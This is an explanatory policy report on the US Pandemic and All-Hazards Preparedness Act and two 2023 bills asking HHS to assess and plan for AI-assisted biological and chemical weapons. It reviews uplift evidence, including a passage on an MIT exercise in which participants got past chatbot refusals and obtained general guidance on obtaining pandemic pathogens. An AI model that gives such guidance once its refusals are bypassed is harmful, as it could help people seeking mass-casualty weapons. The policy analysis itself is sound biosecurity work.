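# AI biosecurity bills in the 2023–2024 reauthorization of the US Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act

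## What is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, and why must Congress renew it?

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) is the 2006 law behind most of the US government's health emergency programmes. It puts the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of the medical side of the federal response to epidemics, natural disasters and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress renewed the law, with changes, in 2013 and 2019, and many of its provisions were due to expire in September 2023. That summer, while committees were considering a third renewal, members of Congress introduced two short bills on AI and biological weapons. The bills' best chance of becoming law was as part of the renewal.

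### What Congress built in 2006

Before the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, Congress had authorized preparedness grants to states in 2000 and enlarged them in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. In 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act to create a market for drugs and vaccines that few private customers would buy. Two events in 2005 showed how poorly these programs were coordinated. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* (2007), recounted how a new avian influenza was spreading across Europe and Asia when Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. During Katrina, the Federal Emergency Management Agency deployed teams from the National Disaster Medical System, a reserve of medical personnel, without HHS staff knowing.

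Congress moved those teams back to HHS and put one official over them. The *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2006) gives that role to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who is the HHS Secretary's principal adviser on health emergencies. The President appoints the Assistant Secretary with the Senate's consent. In February 2023, HHS finished turning the Assistant Secretary's office, ASPR, into a full operating division called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, according to a Congressional Research Service overview, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024).

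The 2006 law also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which supports the late-stage development, manufacture and purchase of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use in a health emergency or attack). BARDA was meant to fix problems with BioShield. Under the 2004 rules, the government promised to buy a product but paid only on delivery, which could be eight years away, and criticism grew after the largest contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, was cancelled. The 2006 law let HHS pay companies as they reached milestones, and companies could keep the money even if they never delivered the product. *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits BARDA with supporting 95 countermeasures through Food and Drug Administration approval, licensure or clearance.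 The center is urging Congress to pass a full renewal, and its figure does not show how many of those products would have been approved without BARDA.

The Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and supplies, is older than PAHPA. According to ASPR (2026), it was first used in a real emergency on September 11, 2001, when supplies reached New York within seven hours. Congress wrote the stockpile into law in 2002. In 2006, Congress made the Assistant Secretary responsible for coordinating it and required HHS to review its contents every year.

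State and local governments lead preparedness in their own communities, and two federal grant programmes help pay for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme supports health departments, and ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program supports hospitals and other health care providers. For fiscal year 2003, Congress authorized $1.08 billion for the health department grants and $520 million for the hospital grants. In 2006 it extended both programmes, required states to match part of the money, and allowed HHS to withhold funds from states that did not meet requirements. In *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (2026), written for the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, Catherine Murphy reports that the two programmes still fund a significant portion of state, local and territorial preparedness.

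### What the renewals of 2013 and 2019 changed

Each renewal followed an emergency and added provisions in response to it. The H1N1 influenza pandemic had mainly affected children, so in 2013 Congress added provisions on children's medical needs. It also let states temporarily reassign some federally funded health staff during a declared emergency and included a title on how the Food and Drug Administration handles countermeasures. After outbreaks of Ebola and Zika, the 2019 renewal added several CDC infectious disease programmes that earlier versions had left out.

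The 2019 law also wrote into statute the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), the committee that decides which countermeasures the government needs. HHS had set it up in 2006. According to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies study what adversaries might do, other partners consider how new pathogens could emerge in nature, and the threats that pose the greatest risk to national security become priorities for countermeasure work.

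Congress missed the renewal deadline in 2023, as it had for both earlier renewals. The 2006 law authorized appropriations through fiscal year 2011, which ended in September 2011, but the President did not sign the first renewal until March 2013. That renewal authorized the state grants for 2014 to 2018, as HealthExec reported in *Obama signs off on disaster preparedness legislation*. The second renewal became law in June 2019, almost nine months after fiscal year 2018 ended.

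### Where the law sits: sections 2811 and 2802

Most of PAHPA's provisions amend Titles III and XXVIII of an older statute, the Public Health Service Act of 1944, while several of those on the Food and Drug Administration amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The same text can therefore have several section numbers. For example, section 102 of PAHPA inserted a new section 2811 into the Public Health Service Act, which appears in the US Code as section 300hh–10 of Title 42. A renewal bill likewise strikes words, dates and sums from the older act and inserts new ones.

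Section 2811 establishes the post of Assistant Secretary and lists its duties. In the U.S. Code's *§ 300hh–10*, which includes amendments up to December 2022, the Assistant Secretary must:

- advise the HHS Secretary, and train and deploy federal medical personnel
- oversee the advanced development and purchase of countermeasures, with a five-year budget plan that ASPR updates every March
- run the Hospital Preparedness Program, BARDA and the National Disaster Medical System, and coordinate the stockpile and the health department grants
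- work with the CDC, the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and others "to maintain a current assessment of national security threats" that could cause a public health emergency
- appear before the responsible House and Senate committees each fiscal year, unless the chair waives the hearing.

The threat assessment duty dates from 2019 and the yearly hearing from December 2022.

Section 2802 requires HHS to send Congress a National Health Security Strategy, with a plan for carrying it out, every four years. Congress first set the cycle to begin in 2009, then reset the start to 2014 and, in the 2019 renewal, to 2018, so editions are due in 2018, 2022 and 2026. HHS published the 2019–2022 edition in January 2019, according to Campus Safety's *HHS Releases 2019-2022 National Health Security Strategy* (2019).

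The strategy originally had six goals, including disease detection, hospital capacity and the needs of people at special risk. The 2013 renewal added countermeasures and community resilience, and the 2019 renewal added animal and plant disease and threats from abroad, bringing the total to ten. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 300hh–1*, HHS has had to describe potential health security threats in the strategy since 2019, as well as how it will meet the goals. Neither section mentions AI or requires HHS to consider it, but both are broad enough for HHS to treat it as one source of biological risk.

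### Authorization, appropriation and end dates

Congress authorizes programmes and funds them in separate laws. An authorization gives a programme its legal basis and terms, and often specifies how much money Congress may provide in particular years. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year. An authorized programme can receive no money, and a programme whose authorization has expired can still be funded, because an appropriations act is a law in its own right.

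The Hospital Preparedness Program's authorization of appropriations, for example, expired at the end of fiscal year 2023, on 30 September. Congress still funded the program for fiscal year 2024, as well as the CDC's grants to health departments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hospitals therefore kept the program, but without a multi-year statement from Congress of how much it intended to spend and on what terms.

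Most of the expired provisions were of this kind. A smaller group has true end dates, after which the legal power itself ends. This group includes the authority to reassign state health staff in an emergency and several advisory committees on children, older people and people with disabilities. Congress temporarily extended seven such provisions to 31 December 2024.

Other parts have no end date, including the post of Assistant Secretary and the duty to write the National Health Security Strategy. One subsection of section 2811 contains both permanent and temporary provisions. Its first paragraph requires the Assistant Secretary to carry out initiatives against pandemic influenza and other serious threats, with no time limit. Its second paragraph authorizes $250 million a year for that work, but only for fiscal years 2019 through 2023, so the duty remained after the funding authorization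 expired.

Public statements often describe the lapse more broadly than the research service does. The Johns Hopkins center writes that the PAHPA "framework" expired in September 2023, and *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office, says that "core" authorities expired that year. The research service's narrower account better fits both the statute and ASPR's continued work. *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026), published by ASPR, describes how the agency's regional coordinators helped keep dialysis patients alive in the Northern Mariana Islands after a 2026 typhoon, and it traces the power to use such staff to PAHPA and its renewals.

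ASPR would continue to exist without renewal. The case for renewal is that without it, time-limited powers would end, agencies and manufacturers could not plan around short extensions, and the law would not be updated. Trahan's office stresses the uncertainty for countermeasure suppliers, who have few customers besides the government. The chance to update the law mattered most to anyone with a new proposal, because an end date leads the committees to review the whole statute every few years, and both earlier renewals added duties that were not in the original.

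### How a bill becomes law, and why small bills look for a larger one

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee. PAHPA bills go to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee may hold a markup, a meeting at which its members amend the bill and vote on it. If they approve it, the bill goes to the full chamber, where the leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. The House and the Senate must then pass identical text before the bill goes to the President for signature.

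Committees do not have to act on the bills they receive, and because committee and floor time are scarce, a bill can stall even when no one opposes it. The tracking site Congress Docket lists a health bill that reached the Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2025 but was not taken up by its subcommittee until May 2026. The full committee then approved the bill 48 to 0, so the delay does not suggest strong opposition.

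Congress passed the two PAHPA renewals in different ways. The Congressional Record's entry for the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act of 2013* shows that the Senate replaced the whole text of a House bill with its own, and the House accepted the substitute. In 2019 the Senate passed its own bill on 16 May, and the House passed the same text on 4 June. Both times the House acted under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and needs a two-thirds majority. Anyone who wants to add to a bill passed this way must do so earlier, in committee or in the negotiations between the chambers.

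For these reasons, sponsors of a small bill look for a legislative vehicle, a larger bill that is likely to pass and can carry their text. Congress created BARDA this way. During 2005 and 2006, members introduced at least six bills to improve Project BioShield, separately from PAHPA. In December 2006, Congress added BioShield provisions to PAHPA as a new Title IV, whose first section established BARDA, and passed the combined bill. In the same Congress, a 2005 Senate bill on scholarships and loan repayment for public health workers did not advance, but a narrower loan repayment project became law as part of PAHPA. Year-end spending bills also serve as vehicles. The pandemic preparedness law of December 2022, which added the yearly hearing to section 2811, passed as part of one.

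A reauthorization bill can carry only so many other measures, because each addition can bring a new dispute. In July 2023, House members disagreed over whether PAHPA was the right vehicle for measures on drug shortages, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) in *House Advances PAHPA and CHGME Reauthorization Bills*. The Congressional Research Service called which issues belonged in that renewal a key point of debate.

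A renewal bill must also become law before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. If it doesn't, its sponsors may introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through every vote again. The House first passed the 2019 renewal in late 2018, but that Congress ended before the bill became law, and members had to reintroduce it in January 2019, as the American Hospital Association reported in *House passes legislation to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2019). The House passed it again on the day it was reintroduced, but a renewal didn't reach the President for another five months. Bills introduced in July 2023 had until the first days of January 2025 to become law.

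## Why did lawmakers ask the health department to study AI and biological weapons in July 2023?

The sponsors said they wanted the government to understand a possible danger before it caused harm. Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills on 18 July 2023. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (the risk assessment bill) would have the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) study the risk, and the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (the strategy bill) would have it plan a response. Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, led the House version of the risk assessment bill. Budd's office cited two small demonstrations as evidence, but neither tested whether AI could help someone make a working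 weapon.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Eshoo introduced the House bill on 18 July. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists three sponsors besides her and Crenshaw: Democrats David Trone and Dean Phillips, and Republican Marcus Molinaro. Markey formally introduced the Senate version a day later (ProPublica, 2023). He and Budd sat on the Senate committee that handles PAHPA.

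Senator Markey's office (2023) cited growing warnings that AI could let people with limited technical knowledge design chemical and biological weapons. Markey said the government had "fallen behind before" on emerging technologies and that Americans could face the consequences for decades if it did not act early. He described health security as a national security issue rather than a partisan one. Budd said the government "must not be caught flat-footed" and should start preparing. Both senators argued for precaution, and neither claimed that anyone had already used AI to make such a weapon. The announcement came a week before Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to the Senate on 25 July, so his testimony cannot have prompted the bills.

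The senators explained why they wanted a study but said little about why HHS should do it. Federal agencies were still working out how to study and regulate AI risks, as FedScoop reported in *Senators propose new bipartisan AI legislation focused on national health security*, and no agency had an obvious claim to the job. The senators probably chose HHS partly because the Assistant Secretary already had a duty to keep a current assessment of threats to public health, and partly because their own committee oversees the department. Both reasons are inferences from the law and the senators' committee seats.

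Markey had briefly raised the subject a month earlier. On 22 June he and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and technical studies for Congress, to assess the harms of generative AI. Most of the letter, which Senator Markey's office (2023) published, concerns scams, fake pornographic images, harmful chatbot advice, working conditions and energy use. One sentence mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. None of the senators' 13 questions to GAO mentions biological weapons by name, although the last covers risks that could lead to injury, death or even human extinction.

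In June, GAO had itself written that generative AI could help produce new chemical warfare compounds. It agreed to do the assessment, as FedScoop reported in *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. In April 2025 it published a report on generative AI's environmental and human effects, which Senator Markey's office (2025) welcomed mainly for its findings on the environment. The July bills took up only one of the letter's many concerns and gave it to a department responsible for health emergencies.

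Eshoo's other bills suggest a similar interest in disasters that could overwhelm the health system. She introduced one on the health impacts of nuclear war and one on synthetic DNA the same day as the AI bill, according to Congress Docket's *Bills Sponsored*.

### The four endorsing organisations

Four organisations endorsed the risk assessment bill:

- the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre on epidemics and biological threats
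- the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers
- the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation
- the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and innovation policy.

The bill's supporters outside Congress publicly gave reasons close to the sponsors' own. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said that threats often emerge in unanticipated ways and that the government should identify them early. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, said the bill would make the country more resilient to engineered, accidental and natural biological threats. He did not mention AI in his statement.

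In *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023), Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, presented the AI strategy bill as a way to protect the public while keeping the United States at the forefront of innovation. The other bill in the title concerned gene synthesis.

These endorsements show that policy specialists thought the question deserved federal attention. They do not help establish how large the risk was, because none of the published statements contained new evidence about what AI systems could do.

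### What the evidence showed in 2023

In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, Senator Budd's office named two studies as grounds for concern. Markey and Peters had cited both in their June letter, the first through a news article. One study used AI software that designs molecules, and the other used chatbots.

The molecule study came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in Budd's home state. Organizers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Its researchers normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. This time they set their software to look for toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates. These included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted would be more toxic than an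 established nerve agent, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The researchers published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 (Budd's office misdated it to 2019) and briefed the White House science office.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not narrow down the list or test any of the substances, so the toxicity figures remained predictions. The people running the software were also specialists, and the study concerned chemical weapons rather than biological ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that ideas that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in past programmes. She thought regulation could be premature without proof that the technology made weapons development easier. Elana Fertig, a computational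 scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in the same article that generating so many hazardous candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

Six weeks before the senators announced their bills, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without graduate-level science training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and gave general guidance on how a person might obtain them. Two groups got around the chatbots' refusals with techniques that were easy to find online, and the third met no refusals. Soice, Rocha and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, chatbots would make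 them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from the exercise. Soice and colleagues described it as qualitative, without detailed records or a plan registered in advance. No comparison group worked with search engines alone, so the results cannot show how much the chatbots added. Participants had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and nobody attempted laboratory work. Soice and colleagues also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet give a non-expert enough guidance to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause one. Budd's office left out these limits when it wrote that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses".

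The missing comparison matters because the policy question is about uplift, meaning how much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm compared with other available tools. Much of the information the chatbots gave was already public. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month, called it an open question whether chatbots taught people about such topics better than search engines did. It said they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and point out something the beginner did not know to ask about. In July 2023 there was therefore a plausible mechanism but no measurement of its effect. This was a reasonable basis for the study that the risk assessment bill proposed, but weak evidence that the threat had arrived.

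### The gene synthesis bill of the same week

Soice and colleagues also recommended universal screening of synthetic DNA, because a person who learns about a pathogen from a chatbot still needs the physical material. Three of the four lead sponsors introduced gene synthesis bills that week. Markey and Eshoo proposed mandatory screening in the U.S. Senate's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) and its House companion (2023), which Eshoo introduced on 18 July, a day before Markey introduced the Senate bill. HHS would have to require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the equipment that produces it, to screen for misuse. Federal agencies and anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from suppliers that HHS had verified, and violators could lose federal research funding. Budd instead joined Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, on the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*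 (2023), which would require HHS to update its screening guidance, maintain a list of sequences of concern and review the industry. Companies could still decline to follow the guidance, which was voluntary and dated from 2010, according to Hickenlooper and Budd's (2023) summary of the bill. The Johns Hopkins center backed the mandatory version, partly because companies that already screened their orders bore costs that less careful competitors avoided.

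### What later evidence shows about uplift

A laboratory trial with a proper comparison group did not appear until February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

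Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource in a survey at the end, and the AI group found the models less helpful as the weeks passed. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

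This result does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, although that difference also fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before stopping.

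To make more use of these partial results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit better than a dramatic one, but the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit or none at all.

The trial is also a limited guide to the threat. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and because the participants were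 beginners, the trial reveals little about how much AI could help a trained biologist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

AI developers have made more cautious judgements about their own products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That July OpenAI placed its ChatGPT agent in the "High" category for biological and chemical capability, which it called a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies still treat biology as a major risk in their 2026 frameworks, according to the Congressional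 Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anthropic's proposed policy framework, for example, lists biological weapons as one of four risks that governments should address.

The companies' decisions are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what a group of beginners achieved on average, while Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether they could safely rule out that their models gave a dangerous amount of help. A company can reasonably add safeguards before anyone has measured harm, but that decision is weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial.

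Sceptics stress that having information is far from having a working weapon. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone must still make and test an AI-generated biological design to learn whether it is useful, and that many designs may not be viable. The trial gives some support to this view, since 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory. But the obstacle may become smaller. The research service also describes automated laboratories that can run experiments with little human involvement, and cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might miss some AI-designed DNA sequences.

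Two of the bill's endorsers have kept pressing for federal work on these risks, but they now want the Department of Commerce to do much of it. In September 2025, NTI (2025) asked Congress for at least $8 million a year for the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly to develop safety standards for AI in biology. That December, Pannu (2025), a scholar at the Johns Hopkins center, recommended in written testimony to the House that Congress give the same office the resources to track the risks and benefits of AI models and the authority to define which biological models pose risks to society.

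## What would the two AI bills have required?

The risk assessment bill would have required the Assistant Secretary to examine whether people could use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. The strategy bill would have given the HHS Secretary 180 days to send Congress a plan for dealing with AI misuse that threatens the nation's health. Neither bill authorized any money or gave HHS power over the companies that develop AI.

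### The risk assessment bill

Apart from its short title, H.R. 4704 has one section, which would have added a subsection (h) to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act. The subsection would have required the Assistant Secretary to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether people can use advances in AI, "intentionally or unintentionally", to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons.

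The word "shall" would have made the assessment a legal duty, so the Assistant Secretary could not have skipped it even if other threats seemed more urgent. The duty would have covered accidents as well as attacks, including those in which a researcher using AI in good faith creates something dangerous. It would also have covered chemical weapons, and therefore the kind of molecule-designing software that Budd's office had cited as a concern.

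The bill does not define AI. It gives two examples, open-source models and large language models (the systems behind chatbots), but introduces them with "such as", so software that designs proteins or drug molecules would also count.

The list of harms is less clear. "Novel" comes directly before "pathogens" and may or may not apply to "viruses" too. If it does, help with re-creating a known virus would be covered only as help with a bioweapon. The difference could matter in practice, because the chatbots in the MIT classroom exercise named known pathogens. Nothing in the text would have prevented the Assistant Secretary from reading the list broadly.

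A more serious weakness is that the word "whether" allows a yes or no answer. The bill does not mention uplift, so ASPR could have met the requirement by funding a controlled trial or with a demonstration like the MIT exercise, which had no comparison group.

The "strategic initiatives" can be read in two ways. The bill's official title refers to initiatives "to address threats", and the Congressional Research Service likewise summarized the bill as a duty to assess the risks and then address them. On that reading, ASPR would have had to act on what it found. But the operative words are "to address whether", and monitoring and research might be enough to satisfy them. The official title also mentions "other emerging technology fields", but subsection (h) covers only AI.

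### What the bill made optional

The initiatives "may include" two further activities, but the law would not have required the Assistant Secretary to do either. The first is regular monitoring and research on global biological catastrophic risks, meaning events in which biological agents could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or global security. This work is not limited to AI and would also cover a natural pandemic. The second is a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy.

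Some published descriptions overstate what the bill requires. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, states that the bill "requires" the Assistant Secretary to put the summary in the strategy. The law firm Akin wrote in *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) that ASPR would have to issue a report on the potential risks, but the bill requires no report. The Congressional Research Service correctly gives the strategy as an example of what ASPR might do. Because the summary is optional, the bill does not guarantee any written product that Congress or the public would see.

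Akin also gives the House bill's number as H.R. 4702. The correct number is H.R. 4704.

The House and Senate versions have the same operative words, but the two senators posted copies with different headings. Budd's copy has the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks", like the House bill, while Markey's has "Assessment of emerging risks of artificial intelligence". The official title of S. 2399, as listed by the American Institute of Physics, matches Markey's copy, so the Senate probably received his version. The difference has little practical effect, because subsection (h) sets no interval for the assessments.

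### New power or only direction?

Subsection (h) opens with "In carrying out subsection (b)(4)(I)", which refers to the 2019 threat awareness duty. Under that duty, the Assistant Secretary works with other agencies to keep a current assessment of national security threats. The U.S. Code also requires this work to inform preparedness for the whole range of threats that could cause a public health emergency.

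A weapon developed with the help of AI falls within that range, so ASPR could have studied the question in July 2023 without a new law. Section 2811 also lets the HHS Secretary give the Assistant Secretary other duties, so the Secretary could have ordered the study at any time. The bill would have given ASPR almost no new power, and its main legal effect would have been to require work that ASPR was already free to do.

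The new subsection might have given ASPR a clearer basis for work unrelated to drugs and vaccines, such as testing AI models. Section 2811 already requires "strategic initiatives or activities" against pandemic influenza and other serious threats, but it ties them to developing and buying medical countermeasures. The bill used the same phrase but tied it to threat awareness instead.

Direction from Congress can still be useful, because a Secretary's instruction lasts only as long as that Secretary or a successor wants it to. Subsection (h) had no end date, so it would have bound later administrations until Congress changed it.

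Committee members would also have had a firmer basis for asking questions. Section 2811 suggests topics for the Assistant Secretary's yearly hearings, including work under subsection (b)(4)(I). Members could have asked about the AI assessment at these hearings, and moved to a closed session if the answer was sensitive. But a committee chair can waive the hearing, and the bill set no deadline. If ASPR had done very little, Congress would have struggled to show that ASPR had broken the law.

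### The strategy bill

The strategy bill gives the main duty to the HHS Secretary. Senator Edward Markey's *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023) describes both bills as directing the Assistant Secretary to conduct risk assessments, but only the risk assessment bill does so. Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill as S. 501 in February 2025, as Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) announced.

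The 2023 text appears in the U.S. Congress' *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023). Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have had to send the relevant committees a strategy for public health preparedness, response and biodefense. Its subject was the misuse of AI in ways that threaten "national health security", a phrase the bill does not define. The strategy had to include:

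- a framework for preparing for and responding to these risks
- the Secretary's own duties, functions and preparedness goals, with metrics to measure success
- the gaps in public health capabilities that stand in the way of those goals
- strategies to close the gaps and strengthen emergency preparedness and response
- strategies to mitigate the risks of AI misuse, covering at least the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

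The metrics would have given congressional committees a standard for judging HHS later. But the bill did not require a progress report, so members would have had to ask for the results.

The duty to mitigate the risks goes furthest. Hospitals, laboratories and stockpiles help after people fall ill, but mitigating the development of a weapon means acting while someone is still designing or making it. HHS had some influence at that stage, for example through its voluntary guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, but it did not regulate AI developers. The Secretary would have had to rely on other agencies or on companies' cooperation for much of this part of the strategy.

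Both risks that the strategy bill names as a minimum are biological, although Budd spoke of "AI-generated threats like biological or chemical weapons" when the senators announced the bills. The Secretary could have added other risks, and the general duty is broad enough to include chemical attacks, but a strategy that left them out could still have met the minimum. The strategy bill is also narrower than the risk assessment bill in one respect, because the word "misuse" clearly covers deliberate harm but may not cover accidents.

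### Consultation, definitions and sensitive material

The bill would have required the Secretary to consult stakeholders while preparing the strategy, including developers of medical countermeasures (defined using three legal categories from the Public Health Service Act) and people "with an understanding of artificial intelligence technologies". It did not specify how many people HHS should consult, require a public comment period or oblige anyone to answer. HHS could have met the AI requirement by consulting either AI companies or academics. The bill named no other federal agency that the Secretary had to consult, whereas the threat awareness duty in section 2811 lists several.

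The bill takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law for fiscal year 2019. Stanford Law School counts five definitions in that section. One covers any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve its performance when exposed to data. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* shows that the section introduces them with "includes the following", so the meaning of AI is not limited to those five.

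The definition easily covers chatbots and drug-discovery software, and probably a good deal of ordinary statistical software too. This breadth does little harm in the strategy bill, where the definition only determines what HHS plans for. It would be a problem in a law that placed duties on developers, because companies would need to know whether the law applied to them.

The Secretary would have had to give the strategy to the Senate and House health committees, and to any other committee with jurisdiction, in a way that did not compromise national security. That would have let HHS discuss specific weaknesses without revealing them to potential attackers. But the bill did not require a public version. By contrast, section 2811 requires the Assistant Secretary to publish the five-year countermeasures budget plan every year, with sensitive material protected. Without a similar requirement,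 hospitals and state health departments might never have seen an AI strategy that depended partly on them.

### The change to section 2811(b)(4)(D)

The strategy bill would also have amended the Assistant Secretary's coordination duties. Subsection (b)(4)(D) of section 2811 makes the Assistant Secretary responsible for coordinating policy and giving strategic direction before, during and after public health emergencies. It applies to federal responses under the general national response plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, which Congress added in 2019.

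The bill would have divided this text into numbered clauses and added a third, for federal responses covered by the new AI strategy. The drafters appear to have followed the 2019 cybersecurity wording, which also refers to threats to "national health security". The change would have made clear who should coordinate the medical side of an emergency involving AI, but it would not have put the Assistant Secretary in charge of the intelligence agencies, the police or AI companies.

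The new clause would have had little practical effect unless HHS's strategy planned specific responses for the Assistant Secretary to coordinate. The clause was permanent, but the bill required only one strategy and no updates, so in 2030 the law could still have referred to a document from 2024.

### How the two bills compare

| | Risk assessment bill (S. 2399, H.R. 4704) | Strategy bill (S. 2346) |
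|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Assistant Secretary | The HHS Secretary, with the Assistant Secretary coordinating the responses covered by the strategy |
| Deadline | None | 180 days after enactment |
| Scope | Intentional or unintentional use of AI to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons | Misuse of AI that threatens national health security, including at least biological weapons and treatment-resistant viruses and bacteria |
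| Output | Risk assessments and related initiatives, with an optional summary in the National Health Security Strategy | A strategy for congressional committees, with no public version required |
| Recurrence | A continuing duty with no set interval | One strategy, with no required updates |
| Money | None authorized | None authorized |
| Power over AI developers | None | None, and consultation is voluntary for them |

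The bills do not refer to each other, so Congress could have passed either one alone. If both had passed, HHS might have written the strategy before it had the evidence from the assessment, because only the strategy had a deadline and nothing required the Secretary to wait for the Assistant Secretary's findings. HHS could have solved this by doing a first assessment during the 180 days, but that would have left little time for laboratory work. In the controlled trial published in 2026, the experiments alone took eight weeks.

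### When the results would have been due

If the President had signed both bills on 1 October 2023, the day after many PAHPA provisions expired, the strategy would have been due 180 days later, on 29 March 2024. If he had signed them on 31 December 2024, just before that Congress ended, it would have been due on 29 June 2025.

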